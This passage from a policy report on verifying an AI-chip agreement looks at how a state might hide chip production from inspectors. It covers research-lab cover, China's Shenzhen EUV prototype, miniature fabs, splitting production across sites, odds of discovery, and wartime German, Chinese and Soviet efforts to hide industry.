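Secrecy at these sites also attracts little suspicion, because chipmakers have commercial reasons for it. METI's committee examined Rapidus's yields and its talks with customers, but the ministry left the details out of the published summary to protect the company's competitive position. NY CREATES advertises that it runs shared operations for several tenants and manages their intellectual property. A locked bay in such a building could belong to a chipmaker hiding its process from rivals.

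A state could also claim for years that a large pilot line was still in development while sending its good dies to a secret data centre. Missed deadlines would not be evidence of this, because honest companies miss them too.

### Disadvantages of a research cover

The main disadvantage of this cover is that secret production would take over the facility. An extra 1,000 secret wafers a month would be easy to overlook in a 28 nm fab that starts 40,000, but they would exceed Albany's entire full-process capacity. Other tenants would find the machines permanently busy, and most real research would stop.

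Research machines are set up for flexibility. An etching chamber might process different materials on the same day, and residue on its walls can affect the next wafer. Engineers can correct for this with cleaning and test wafers, but that takes time. A production fab reserves each chamber for a single step and keeps its settings fixed, which makes results more repeatable. If a state ran its institute that way, it would get more good dies, but the institute would look less like a laboratory.

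The people who use a research cleanroom can also expose a hidden fab. Doctoral students leave after a few years, often for jobs abroad, and visiting researchers go home. Many users can see the booking records for shared tools, and researchers' papers often describe the equipment they used. A state could keep students out and forbid publication, but outsiders can infer secret work when papers suddenly stop appearing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

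Inspectors could check whether a site keeps making the same chip. Researchers usually run small batches and keep changing the design, whereas the small reference fab would have about 128 boxes of wafers in process, many of them carrying the same large processor. A scanner log showing the same 80 masks in use every day for months would be hard to explain as research. This test would work less well at a pilot line about to become a factory, because engineers there repeat one design to find the causes of its flaws. Inspectors would then need to track where the working dies go after they leave the building.

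An institute like Albany could therefore produce a strategically useful number of AI chips only by giving up most of its research. It would be more useful to a cheating state as a place to develop a process for a hidden fab. A pilot line on the scale of Rapidus is effectively a fab. An agreement should cover research lines that have immersion or EUV scanners, even if they sell nothing.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

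China has kept one major chipmaking laboratory out of public view. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a prototype EUV scanner that a team of former ASML engineers completed in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. ASML's best EUV machines are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tonnes. The Chinese team failed to match that size and built a machine many times larger to get more power, which fills nearly an entire factory floor.

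The prototype could generate EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. Its optics were a major weakness, because the team had struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

Nobody outside the compound was supposed to know what the team was building, or even that its members were there. One recruit from ASML received an identity card in a false name. Inside, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by those names.

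Huawei helps coordinate the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and institutes across China. Its chip staff often sleep at work and cannot go home during the week. Managers restrict phone use on the more sensitive teams and keep teams apart so that few people know the whole plan.

The project became public because people who knew about it talked to journalists. Reuters relied mainly on two of them and confirmed particular points with others. Its story appeared in December 2025, months after the machine was finished and about six years into the government's drive for self-sufficiency in chips.

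Some signs had been visible earlier. Huawei recruiters had approached ASML employees since at least 2020. A state optics institute had advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, and a team led by ASML's former head of light-source technology had filed eight patents in 18 months. These signs suggested that China was working on EUV, as expected, but they did not show whether a machine existed or where it was. The allies watching Fordow had a similar problem until they learned about the equipment inside.

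In October 2026, Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, publicly confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). But the machine was apparently not much closer to production, as Reuters still described it in 2026 as years away.

That month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, also presented an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, compared with several hundred in ASML's production machines. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the device three to five years from mass production. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China will have a viable EUV scanner within ten years. The start-up's light source is a separate project from the machine in Shenzhen, so little can be inferred about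 that machine from the light source's low power.

The case is good evidence that a state can hide the development of a chipmaking machine, but much weaker evidence that it could hide production. Like Fordow, a prototype can stand idle, and it has no output to deliver. A working fab needs supplies every week, and its staff would have to keep the secret for years. Production is also a separate technical problem. Arena's *Stealing Like a State*, an essay on industrial espionage, notes that ASML took fifteen years to get from its first EUV prototype to reliable production.

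The leak also does not show that such projects usually come to light, since those that stayed secret would not appear in the record. The published account names only a city, but an inspector would need to know which building to visit.

The laboratory's work on older DUV scanners may matter more to a verifier than its work on EUV, which neither reference fab uses. Reuters reports that about 100 recent graduates were taking apart and copying components from both types of scanner. The project also bought second-hand parts, sometimes through intermediaries that concealed the buyer. A laboratory that could copy spare parts for immersion scanners could keep a hidden fab running, and inspectors who relied on ASML's sales records would see nothing unusual.

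### Half-inch wafers and a lab on a truck

Some research fabs are so small that a state could put one in an ordinary office. The minimal fab, a Japanese system, uses wafers 12.5 mm across and needs no cleanroom. Each machine handles one wafer at a time and takes a minute per step, according to *Minimal Fab*, a page by AIST, the national research institute behind the system. Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues (2016) give the machines' dimensions as 294 mm wide, 450 mm deep and 1,440 mm high in *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product*. They aimed for a fab that costs a thousandth as much as a conventional one.

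Wafers travel between machines in sealed containers, so only the inside of each machine has to be clean. According to the Russian trade journal Nanoindustry, the machines need little more than electricity, air, nitrogen and an exhaust. Satellite images would show no sign of them, and neighbours probably wouldn't notice them either.

The wafers are too small for a large AI processor. Each has an area of 123 mm², so six together are smaller than one 800 mm² die. The fab would have to make tiny dies and connect many of them.

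Nanoindustry puts the output at about 10,000 half-inch wafers a week, or one a minute around the clock. By area, that equals about 17 ordinary 300 mm wafers, compared with 230 for the small reference fab. Even this rate requires a separate machine for every step, because a single machine doing all 80 exposures in a process could finish only about 126 wafers a week.

Feature size is a bigger limitation. When the Nanoindustry article appeared, some time after 2016, the exposure machine could print only features larger than 500 nm. Its developers hoped to reach 350 nm, and 100 nm with an electron beam.

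A 1994 Intel Pentium, with features of about 600 nm, is a rough guide to what such a fab could make. It had roughly 20,000 transistors per square millimetre and ran at 100 MHz. Nvidia's A100 has about 3,000 times as many transistors in the same area and runs 14 times as fast. If about half of each small wafer is usable, a minimal fab working nonstop for a year without one bad chip would produce around a third of one H100-equivalent. Making 100,000 H100-equivalents in a year would take about 300,000 minimal fabs. Even if this estimate is off by a factor of ten, the idea is impractical.

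A minimal fab is better suited to special chips needed in small numbers. *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (JAXA, 2019) reports that Japan's space agency used one to make prototype circuits for spacecraft. A military could use the same method for simple electronics.

The mobileFab puts three of these machines in a container on a truck, and its organisers plan to show it in Tokyo in December 2026. Its main purpose is education. *Japan puts chipmaking labs inside trucks with mobileFab* (Ferreira, 2026) links the project to a shortage of semiconductor engineers, and *Japan bringt die Chipfertigung auf die Straße* (Richter, 2026) describes plans to take it to universities and companies.

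GeekRadar's *Japan's mobileFab puts a chipmaking lesson on a truck* (2026) describes truck-mounted machines that coat a wafer with resist, expose it and develop it. A fixed laboratory can make the transistors beforehand, leaving students to pattern the wiring. Etching and electrical testing need other equipment. The organisers hope to begin regular visits around April 2027.

One demonstration takes 15 to 20 minutes. At 20 minutes per wafer, a truck operating day and night would pattern 72 wafers a day, with a combined area of about an eighth of one 300 mm wafer. The small reference fab would expose about 2,600 wafer layers a day, so matching its area alone would require around 21,000 trucks.

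## Splitting chipmaking across several sites

A state that could not hide a whole fab in one building might divide the work among several smaller ones. This would be harder than splitting up car production, where engines and gearboxes are routinely made in different towns and each is installed once. A wafer returns to the scanner for every layer, so it would have to travel repeatedly between sites if the scanner and the other tools were in different places.

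### Eighty round trips

*Capacity Planning for Cluster Tools in the Semiconductor Industry* (2016) describes a chipmaking cycle in which each round includes a lithography step. A 7 nm-class process without EUV has about 80 exposures. If the scanners were at one site and the etchers at another, each wafer would make about 80 round trips. With the sites 50 km apart, it would travel about 8,000 km before anyone could test it.

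The small reference fab starts 40 boxes of 25 wafers a month. At 160 journeys per box, drivers would have to move about 105 boxes in each direction every day. That is only a few lorry loads, but deliveries would have to run continuously. If each journey took three hours, including loading and waiting for the next lorry, a wafer would spend 20 days in transit in total.

The time needed to move wafers between sites would not alone rule out splitting production. In *Modelling and Control of Production Systems based on Observed Inter-event Times* (2022), a doctoral thesis on product flows in chipmaking, half of the products spend more than 70% of their time in wafer fabrication waiting. Some journeys would therefore take up time that the wafers would otherwise spend in a queue.

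Contamination is a bigger problem because it accumulates. Suppose each journey added only 0.001 defects per square centimetre. After 160 journeys, the defect density would rise from 0.1 to 0.26, and the yield of an 8 cm² die would fall from 45% to 12%, or from 29 working dies per wafer to 8.

### Hours between steps

Many wafers would spoil before the lorry reached the next site. Kopp, Hassoun and colleagues (2020) simulated a fab with 913 tools making ten products in *Integrating Critical Queue Time Constraints into SMT2020 Simulation Models*. The products need 242 to 583 steps and up to 44 mask layers, and each has between 12 and 42 stretches with a queue-time limit. If a batch misses a limit, the fab will probably have to scrap it. If the number of these stretches rises in proportion to the number of exposures, a 7 nm DUV process might have about 75, almost one for every visit to the scanner.

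The limits below are typical, but each fab sets its own.

| Between these steps | Typical limit | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing the resist and baking it | minutes | traces of ammonia spoil the pattern |
| Cleaning bare silicon and growing crystal on it | under an hour | oxide forms on the surface |
| Cleaning a wafer and heating it in a furnace | 2–4 hours | oxide and contamination build up |
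| Etching trenches for copper and washing out the residue | 2–12 hours | fluorine in the residue corrodes exposed copper |
| Depositing a thin copper layer and plating more on top | 8–24 hours | the thin layer oxidises |
| Polishing copper and covering it | 4–24 hours | the copper corrodes |
| Covering a layer with a protective film and starting the next | days to weeks | little, if the wafer stays clean and dry |

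Some steps must follow each other so quickly that fabs use connected machines for them. The machine that coats wafers with resist and develops it usually connects directly to the scanner. Cluster tools join several process chambers and pass wafers between them in a vacuum so that air cannot oxidise the surface.

Fins make one of these limits especially strict. Engineers can clean bare silicon by baking it in hydrogen above 800 °C, but that much heat can round the corners of fins, so they have to keep the surface clean from the start. In *Use of a Purged FOUP to Improve H-Terminated Silicon Surface Stability*, Wostyn, Rondas and colleagues (2014) left clean wafers for an hour in a FOUP, the plastic box that carries wafers around a fab. The crystal they then grew on these wafers was worse than the crystal on wafers that had waited in the growth machine's loading chamber. Filling the box with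 nitrogen reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

A fab can meet its time limits by starting a stretch of steps only when every machine it needs is free. Kopp and colleagues point out that this wastes capacity, but the small reference fab has spare capacity because many of its machines are often idle. In one building, it might therefore meet its limits more easily than a busy commercial fab. It would lose that advantage if traffic could delay wafers moving between sites.

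### Inside the box

Sealing wafers in a box keeps dust out but traps vapours inside. The main source is the wafers, according to *Contamination*, a handbook from the vacuum equipment maker Pfeiffer Vacuum. They give off by-products of the previous step, which settle on other wafers or soak into the box's plastic and escape later, when they can contaminate another batch.

*Yield enhancement through new solutions for queue time containment* (2008) found that moisture and acid vapours made crystals grow on etched wafers waiting for their next step. Removing the vapours with a vacuum raised yield by up to 7%. At IBM, Van Roijen, Joshi and colleagues (2014) reported in *Defect Reduction by Nitrogen Purge of Wafer Carriers* that purging the carriers with nitrogen reduced defects in the steps that form gates, grow silicon-germanium and make electrical contacts.

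Some of the damage might appear only after a chip has passed its first tests. *Improving reliability through nitrogen purge of carriers* (van Roijen, Amanda and colleagues, 2015) found that the wait between a dry and a wet etch strongly affected reliability. A secret fab with long waits between steps could fill its data centre with chips that fail early.

Entegris' *Yield Advantages Through Maintaining and Upgrading FOUP Populations* says better purging of wafer boxes became necessary at 7 nm, particularly for copper etching. Entegris has a commercial interest because it sells the boxes, but IBM's results at older nodes support the general point. Ordinary boxes also leak, so for a long journey the state would need airtight outer bags or a nitrogen supply in the lorry.

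Shock is easier to deal with. Suppliers ship blank wafers around the world, and chipmakers fly finished ones to packaging plants, in boxes that hold each wafer firmly by its edge. Vibration can still rub off particles, so the receiving site would have to inspect and wash the wafers. Washing is reasonable when a hard film covers the circuits, but much riskier when the fins are bare.

### Where a state could divide the work

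The best points in the process to divide chipmaking are where the product is stable and has to move only once. The quantities below are for the small reference fab.

| What moves | Amount | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers to the fab | 230 a week, in about 10 boxes | months |
| Masks to the fab | 80 per chip design, about 25 kg, plus replacements | years |
| Wafers from front end to back end | 230 a week | days to weeks, under a protective film |
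| Finished wafers to testing | 230 a week | months |
| Working dies to packaging | 6,600 a week, about 10 kg | months |
| Memory stacks to packaging | 27,000 a week, about 5 kg | years |

One van could make any of these deliveries in a single weekly trip, so a verifier would have little chance of noticing the van from traffic alone.

A state could also divide the chip, making different dies at different sites and joining them during packaging. AI chipmakers already do this with memory. Moving other circuits to an older node would free some space on the 7 nm die, but *A Modern Approach to IP Protection and Trojan Prevention* (2019) warns that the older die can limit the speed and power efficiency of the whole chip. The main calculating circuits would have to stay on the 7 nm die.

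The hardest of these divisions is between the transistors and the wiring, because the second site has to continue building on the same wafer. Researchers have tested this division more directly than the others.

### Transistors from Singapore, wiring from Vermont

The United States tested this division as a way for its intelligence agencies to use the best foreign foundries without revealing what their chips did. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for those agencies, set up the Trusted Integrated Chips programme to develop what it calls split manufacturing. A foreign foundry would build the transistors and perhaps the first layer or two of wiring, and a secure American plant would add the rest.

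*Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011) set out a four-year plan to split chipmaking between a foreign foundry and an American plant, starting at 130 nm and reaching 22 nm. The foundry would use 15 to 25 masks and the American plant 1 to 8. Sandia National Laboratories would coordinate the designs between the two.

Progress was slower than planned. Carl McCants of IARPA told a 2016 workshop that the teams had started at 130 nm, moved to 65 nm and were then working at 28 nm (National Academies, *Optimizing the Air Force Acquisition Strategy of Secure and Reliable Electronic Components*, 2016). They next planned to combine 28 nm transistors with 45 nm wiring. There seems to be no published trial at 7 nm.

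The clearest results come from the 130 nm test chips described in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020). GlobalFoundries made the transistors in Singapore, and IBM added the wiring in Burlington, Vermont. GlobalFoundries also made complete chips on its own for comparison. The two designs were a small memory for processing images and a digital-to-analogue converter.

The researchers measured ten chips. The split memory ran at the same speed as the conventional one, and it took up 75% of the area and used 88% of the power because it had a better memory design. The two versions of the converter performed almost identically. According to an abstract on SemiWiki, a chip industry website, a split after the first metal layer had a negligible effect on speed and area. Another team made a 65 nm programmable chip in two foundries.

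Perez and Pagliarini report roughly 0% faults and a performance loss of about 5% across the successful trials. These results show that the method works, but they are weak evidence about yield. Even if all ten chips in a sample work, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Tests on small chips can also miss problems that would ruin large ones. If splitting the process added 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, 98% of 10 mm² test chips would have none of these flaws, but only 20% of 800 mm² AI dies would. Perez and Pagliarini note that nobody can study the yield of split chips in mass production because nobody mass-produces them.

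### Lining up the two halves

The second site has to place its first connections exactly on top of the first site's wires. Modern fabs make each copper layer together with the vias, the vertical connections beneath it. The first site must therefore stop after a layer of wires, and the second must start with vias. Perez and Pagliarini give a simple condition for the two to fit:

w ≥ v + 2e

where w is the width of the first site's top wires, v is the width of the second site's vias, and e is the margin it needs on each side. Real design rules are more complicated, but the formula shows why the choice of layer matters. The finest wires in a 7 nm chip are about 20 nm wide. A 28 nm fab's smallest vias are more than twice that width, so they could not fit even with no margin.

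Wiring a chip's upper layers, where wires can be hundreds of nanometres wide, is much less complex than making transistors, as *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (2019) says of wiring in general. But Polla says the first metal layers require the same level of fab as the transistors. At 7 nm, a state would therefore have to keep the lower wiring at the advanced site or give the second site similar scanners.

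Scanners at different sites must also line up each layer with the ones beneath it. Each scanner's lens distorts the image slightly differently, so some fabs send a wafer back to the same scanner for its critical layers. A split fab would need to measure the first site's alignment marks at the second site, then correct for both the lens distortion and any bending of the wafer. This is easier with wider wires because they tolerate larger alignment errors.

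*New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a white paper from the American defence industry association NDIA, lists unsolved problems of split manufacturing, including alignment and whether materials from two fabs will stick together and survive heating. Engineers in effect have to develop and qualify a new process for every new pairing. The paper concludes that split manufacturing will not be practical in the near future.

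That verdict rests partly on commercial rivalry, because competing foundries would have to share their most sensitive information. A state that controlled both sites could order them to cooperate. It could also use the same wiring process at both. *New Methods to Instill Trust in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Hays, 2017) raises this as a possible solution. The cheating state's task is easier than the American one in this respect, although it would be attempting a much more advanced node.

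Companies already move part-finished wafers between their own plants. Sony has made light-sensing wafers for its stacked camera sensors at Yamagata in northern Japan and finished them about 1,000 km away on the island of Kyushu. Intel connects neighbouring fabs in Arizona with automated tracks, much as SMIC does with its bridge. These cases show that moving wafers is routine at a well-chosen point in the process or between neighbouring fabs, but not that it would be practical to send them back and forth for every layer.

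### What splitting the small fab would save

The table compares keeping the small reference fab whole with two ways of splitting it. The tool counts are rough estimates, and the cleanroom and power figures are based on them.

| | Tools | Scanners | Cleanroom | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole fab** | 150 | 4 | 4,000 m² | 10 MW |
| **Split after the first metal layer:** transistor site | 110 | 4 | 2,800 m² | 7 MW |
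| Wiring site | 80 | 4 | 2,000 m² | 5 MW |
| **Split before the wide upper wires:** main site | 145 | 4 | 3,700 m² | nearly 10 MW |
| Upper wiring site | 40 | 2 | 1,000 m² | 3 MW |

Both wafer sites need many of the same tools. With an early split, each site needs an immersion scanner and a spare, so the state would have to obtain four scanners secretly instead of two.

In return, each site would draw less than 10 MW, the level below which the satellite-image classifier cited by Koopmanschap and Barten missed data centres. That is an advantage, but anyone who got inside would still recognise a site with 110 tools and a 7 MW supply as a chip fab. The later split is worse for the state because the main site hardly shrinks.

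A state could avoid buying extra tools by sending wafers to a declared mature-node fab for their upper wiring. Inspectors there could easily check for this, since incoming wafers should be blank. They could also learn a lot from a wafer without its upper wiring. Perez and Pagliarini explain that repeated structures such as memory are easy to recognise from the transistor layers alone. An AI processor contains a lot of memory and many identical cores.

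The early split might help keep the project secret from its own workers, because the wiring staff would never need to see how the transistors were made. But the state would have to recruit two groups of process engineers. Some people would also need to know both sites to find the causes of bad yields, since it may not be obvious which site caused a die to fail.

### Secret memory, packaging and mask sites

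A secret memory fab would be harder to hide than the small reference fab, because it would have to start about 3,000 wafers a month. A state would do better to use stockpiled memory or divert wafers from a declared memory fab. At a plant starting 200,000 wafers a month, the diverted wafers would be 1.5% of the total.

Packaging is also concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten say no current alternative matches TSMC's advanced packaging in scale and yield. This strongly constrains a large AI industry but matters less for the small fab, which needs only about 480 packages a day.

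Diverted memory would leave evidence. HBM dies have vertical connections through the silicon that ordinary memory dies lack, so inspectors could identify them by sampling wafers. They could also compare the number of HBM dies a plant made with the number of stacks it sold. A stockpile from before the agreement would be harder to detect, so an early count of existing HBM would be valuable.

A packaging site is much easier to hide than a wafer fab. It could be hidden in a former display plant or in a corner of an ordinary packaging plant. The clearest signs would be machines for bonding HBM and deliveries of large interposers without a matching output of legal AI chips. Testing could take place in the same building, since each package needs another test after assembly.

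A mask shop can be smaller still. Electron-beam writers are fast enough for this work, because each mask can print thousands of wafers. A state could also make its 80 masks at a declared shop, among thousands of other masks. The NDIA paper warns that someone could recover a customer's design from the data files or masks at every stage of mask making. Inspectors could use this weakness to search a mask shop's files for an undeclared AI processor.

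### The chance of finding at least one site

Adding sites gives inspectors more chances to find something. If each of n sites has a chance p of discovery, and the discoveries are independent, the chance of finding at least one follows the same formula as for sampling boxes of wafers:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For five sites with a 10% chance each, this gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

| Number of sites | 5% chance each | 10% chance each | 20% chance each |
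|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% | 36% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 49% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% |

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured the chance of finding a secret fab. If the 10% chance of finding each site is per year, the chance of finding at least one over five years rises to 41% with one site and 93% with five.

Splitting a fab can still lower the risk of discovery if the smaller sites are much harder to find. If a complete fab has a 30% chance of discovery, two sites would be safer only if each had less than a 16% chance, and five only if each had less than 7%. The transistor site in the early split would have nearly three-quarters of the whole fab's tools, so it is hard to see why its chance of discovery would fall by half.

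The formula assumes that the discovery of one site is independent of the others, which is doubtful because the sites would share suppliers, managers and a government whose behaviour might already have attracted attention. A source in the ministry could reveal all of them at once. In the extreme case where inspectors find either every site or none, five sites with a 10% chance of discovery each would have only a 10% chance that any is found. When discoveries tend to happen together, the formula overstates the chance of finding at least one site, but finding one is more likely to expose the rest.

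### What one discovery would lead to

Inspectors could infer from one site that others exist, since packaged processors have to come from a wafer fab, and wafers with transistors but no wiring have to be sent somewhere to be finished. Finding the other sites would be harder. Delivery records, drivers and older satellite images might help, but a van that makes one trip a week leaves few traces, and the state would have a strong reason to stop the trips once inspectors found the first site.

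The other sites might therefore survive, but production could still stop. If each site does one stage, losing any of them stops the output of finished chips. Some stages are easier to replace than others, though. If inspectors closed the packaging site, the fab could keep making dies and store a year's output in a small room while the state built another packaging site. If they closed the mask shop, the fab could continue with the masks it had. Only the loss of the wafer fab would halt the programme for years.

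Complete fabs running in parallel would be more resilient. Ten copies of the small reference fab would match the large one's output, and closing one would reduce output by only a tenth. But they would need 1,500 tools instead of 400, including 40 scanners instead of 10. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding each fab, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one, and one might be enough to prove a violation and end the agreement.

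For the small reference fab, two secret sites make the most sense, one for all the wafer processing and one for packaging and testing. The state might add a secret mask shop if it could not use a declared one. With a 10% chance of discovery for the fab and 5% for each of the other two, the chance that at least one site is discovered would be about 19%, compared with 14% without the mask shop. Splitting the wafer processing itself would add another large site, more scanners and a new source of flaws, while leaving the main fab almost as hard to hide.

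## Earlier hidden industry: wartime Germany, China's Third Front and Soviet closed cities

In 1944 Germany dispersed its entire aircraft industry to protect it from Allied bombers. From 1964 China built factories in mountain valleys and caves. The Soviet Union put its microelectronics industry and part of its nuclear industry in cities that foreigners could not visit. None of these plants made anything as delicate as a 7 nm chip, but the three programs are among the largest known attempts to hide industry. Enough is now known about them to judge how well the hiding worked and what its drawbacks were.

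### German aircraft plants, 1943–45

The fullest account is the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). The survey's team went into Germany at the end of the war, questioned officials and company heads, and recovered production records from caves, cellars and attics.

German industrialists opposed dispersal because they expected it to be inefficient, but the government ordered it after several days of heavy raids in February 1944. Karl-Otto Saur, who ran the programme, planned to split 27 main aircraft plants into 729 small ones, and about 300 of these were in use when the war ended. Horace Gilbert, who worked on the survey, puts the number at 329. Engine makers spread another 51 plants over 249 locations.

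The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimates that Germany lost production of about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944. It attributes roughly half of the loss to bomb damage and half to dispersal and the inefficient working that followed, though this split is only a best guess. German factories reported making 53,000 aircraft in the same period, so dispersal reduced output by about 9,000 out of a possible 71,000, or one in eight. The survey also estimates that Germany would have lost at least as many aircraft if it had left the plants where they were.

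Running the new sites was harder than moving machines and workers to them. Each site needed managers and inspectors, who were in short supply. One senior industrialist estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers, including people to move parts, check them and chase late deliveries. Toolmakers fell behind because every small plant needed its own jigs, the frames that hold parts in position during assembly. It became practically impossible to introduce a design change efficiently at so many sites. The aircraft maker Junkers spent about 50 million reichsmarks on dispersal, and lost three months of engine production when it moved into tunnels at Nordhausen.

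Even so, fighter production rose steeply during 1944. Until early 1943 the industry had been working a single shift and using less than half its capacity, so it could make up much of the loss by working longer hours. A chip fab already runs day and night, so it could not make up losses this way.

### Forest sheds and underground works

The cheapest hiding places were wooden sheds in forests. At Horgau, near Augsburg, the aircraft company Messerschmitt put 845 workers in a cluster of 21 green-roofed buildings under trees whose tops met. They assembled wings, noses and tails for the Me 262 jet fighter. A second forest plant nearby did the final assembly, and pilots took off from the motorway. Allied photo interpreters noticed the aircraft on the motorway but never found any of the forest factories.

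Messerschmitt compared one of these plants with an underground one at the survey's request:

| | Forest plant, Gauting | Underground plant, Kematen |
|---|---|---|
| Production area planned | 5,600 m² | 4,200 m² |
| Production area finished | 5,600 m² | 2,500 m² |
| Construction time | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost | 0.7 million reichsmarks | 4.1 million reichsmarks |
| Time lost to air raids | 50 hours a month | none |

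The underground plant cost about thirteen times as much per square metre of finished production space. Even if the same money would have paid for the rest of the planned area, it would still have cost about eight times as much per square metre.

Germany started digging underground factories on a huge scale because scattered production was hard to run. Early plans called for 2.2 million m² of underground floor space for the aircraft industry. The SS, which ran the concentration camps, took on more than a third of this, and its share later grew to about 1.2 million m². By the end of January 1945, the SS had just under 200,000 m² of production space ready. Old mines and railway tunnels were fairly quick to convert, but some of the newly dug factories never opened.

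| Site | Floor area | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnels at Nordhausen | 93,000 m² | made V-weapons and jet engines |
| Gypsum mine at Neckarelz | 46,000 m² | made engine parts, with constant trouble |
| Salt mine at Tarthun | 19,000 m² | assembled aircraft |
| Quarry at Porta Westfalica | 14,000 m² planned | scheduled to take four and a half months |
| Bunkers at Kaufering and Mühldorf | about 93,000 m² each, planned | half built |

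The Porta Westfalica figures come from an SS progress report of May 1944 in *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica*. The works planned there would have had almost the same floor area as the small reference fab, and Nordhausen had nearly twice the floor area of the large one. Tunnels near Porta Westfalica also housed a factory making radio valves for Philips. This is probably the closest German precedent for an underground fab, though workers can assemble valves by hand.

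Conditions varied widely between sites. Gilbert describes Nordhausen as reasonably satisfactory, with four level entrances, tolerable humidity, and rock that did not corrode the machines and gave off little dust. At Tarthun, the salt walls absorbed moisture and the managers had no complaints about the working space, but the lift was a problem because it had to carry every shift of workers about 490 m down.

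The mine at Neckarelz was much worse. The engine maker Daimler-Benz planned to put 2,500 machine tools and 7,000 workers there, at the top of a primitive road. Damp damaged the machines, falling rock killed people, and the local power supply kept failing. The operators ventilated the mine with unheated air, which made many workers ill. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey, precision work on engine parts became almost impossible. Company officials concluded that an underground plant without its own power, water, foundry and assembly line was "a hopeless undertaking".

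Ventilation can make a mine damper in summer. A cubic metre of air at 25 °C and 80% humidity holds about 18 grams of water vapour, but at 17 °C it can hold only 14.5, so warm air blown into a cool mine leaves nearly 4 grams of water per cubic metre of air on the walls and machines. A modern fab would dry the air first. In that weather, the small reference fab would have to remove about 60 tonnes of water a day from its fresh air to keep the cleanroom at 21 °C and 40% humidity. This would require about 1.7 MW of cooling, which is expensive but routine, and a surface fab in the same climate would need the same amount.

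### The prisoners who dug the tunnels

The German programme depended on forced labour. The first concentration camp prisoners reached Nordhausen on 28 August 1943, and two months later there were 6,800. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum says the SS kept them mostly underground until spring 1944, in unstable tunnels without daylight or fresh air. Death rates were higher than in most other concentration camps.

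About 60,000 people passed through the Mittelbau camps around Nordhausen, and at least 20,000 of them died, according to the Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *History of the concentration camp*. By April 1945 the complex had 39 subcamps. Most of their prisoners were digging tunnels, and the memorial's *Mittelbau Subcamps* page says hardly any of the underground works were completed. Across Germany, the SS's underground projects used perhaps 80,000 to 90,000 prisoners. At the end of 1944, roughly one in ten concentration camp prisoners was working to relocate the aircraft industry.

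A verifier should also consider these deaths when interpreting the German construction times. The SS worked people to death to meet its deadlines and still missed them. A state today would use drilling rigs and loaders, so it would need far fewer diggers and would probably finish sooner.

### How much the Allies knew

Allied intelligence on the German aircraft industry was reasonably good until 1943 but got worse after Germany dispersed its plants. The official Allied estimate for 1944 was 22,440 aircraft, 44% below the 39,807 that German records show the air force received. The US Strategic Bombing Survey attributes this to misread aerial photographs and unreliable informants.

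Code names and false company names did not protect every site, and the Allies repeatedly found and bombed important factories. But Germany only had to hide where its factories were. Everyone knew that it made aircraft, and it could survive the loss of any one small plant. A state with a secret fab has to hide the fab's very existence, and a single discovery could end the agreement.

The underestimate of output is more relevant to a treaty. Inspectors who knew that a state was secretly making chips would still have to work out how many, and the Allies badly underestimated how many aircraft Germany was building even though they saw those aircraft flying every day.

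### China's Third Front

In 1964 most of China's industry stood near the coast, where a few air strikes could have crippled it. Mao Zedong rejected a draft of the next five-year plan and demanded a second industrial base in the interior, called the Third Front. China at first feared an attack mainly from the United States, and later from the Soviet Union as well.

According to *Afterlives of the Third Front*, the Chinese government ordered key factories to be near mountains, dispersed and hidden, sometimes inside caves. Railway builders had a similar rule. The Australian Consulate-General Chengdu's *Third Front Construction* (2020) adds that the exact locations were state secrets. The rule had exceptions, such as two factories on the edge of the city of Luzhou, Sichuan, described in *The Third Front after Sixty Years*. Coastal provinces also built smaller versions of the Third Front, and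 Shandong's included a good deal of electronics.

China spent about 205 billion yuan on the Third Front between 1964 and 1980, nearly 40% of its spending on construction projects. Much of this went on roads, railways and housing that a factory in an existing city would not have needed. Chinese industry may have produced 10 to 15% less in the 1980s than it would have if the government had chosen better sites.

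Electronics was a large part of the Third Front. The best-documented cluster is Base 083 in Guizhou, a poor, mountainous province in the south-west. In *Ordinary Life within an Extraordinary Project*, Kendall (2025) counts ten factories around the town of Kaili and nine around Duyun, and the base took over two more near Zunyi in the mid-1970s. It also had to run hospitals, colleges, a storage facility and its own communications station. According to *Third Front (China)*, Chengdu, Mianyang and Guangyuan in Sichuan also received electronics plants.

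The semiconductor institute at Yongchuan, then in Sichuan, shows that a remote site could do advanced work. In 1972 it made what Chinese histories call the country's first large-scale integrated circuit, about two years after Intel began selling a memory chip of that class. But making a few working samples is much easier than making chips cheaply and reliably in large numbers. When the government stopped insisting on remote sites, much of the industry moved production or started new companies elsewhere:

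| Third Front site | Original work | Where the business went |
|---|---|---|
| Base 083, Guizhou | electronic components | Shenzhen and the suburbs of Guiyang |
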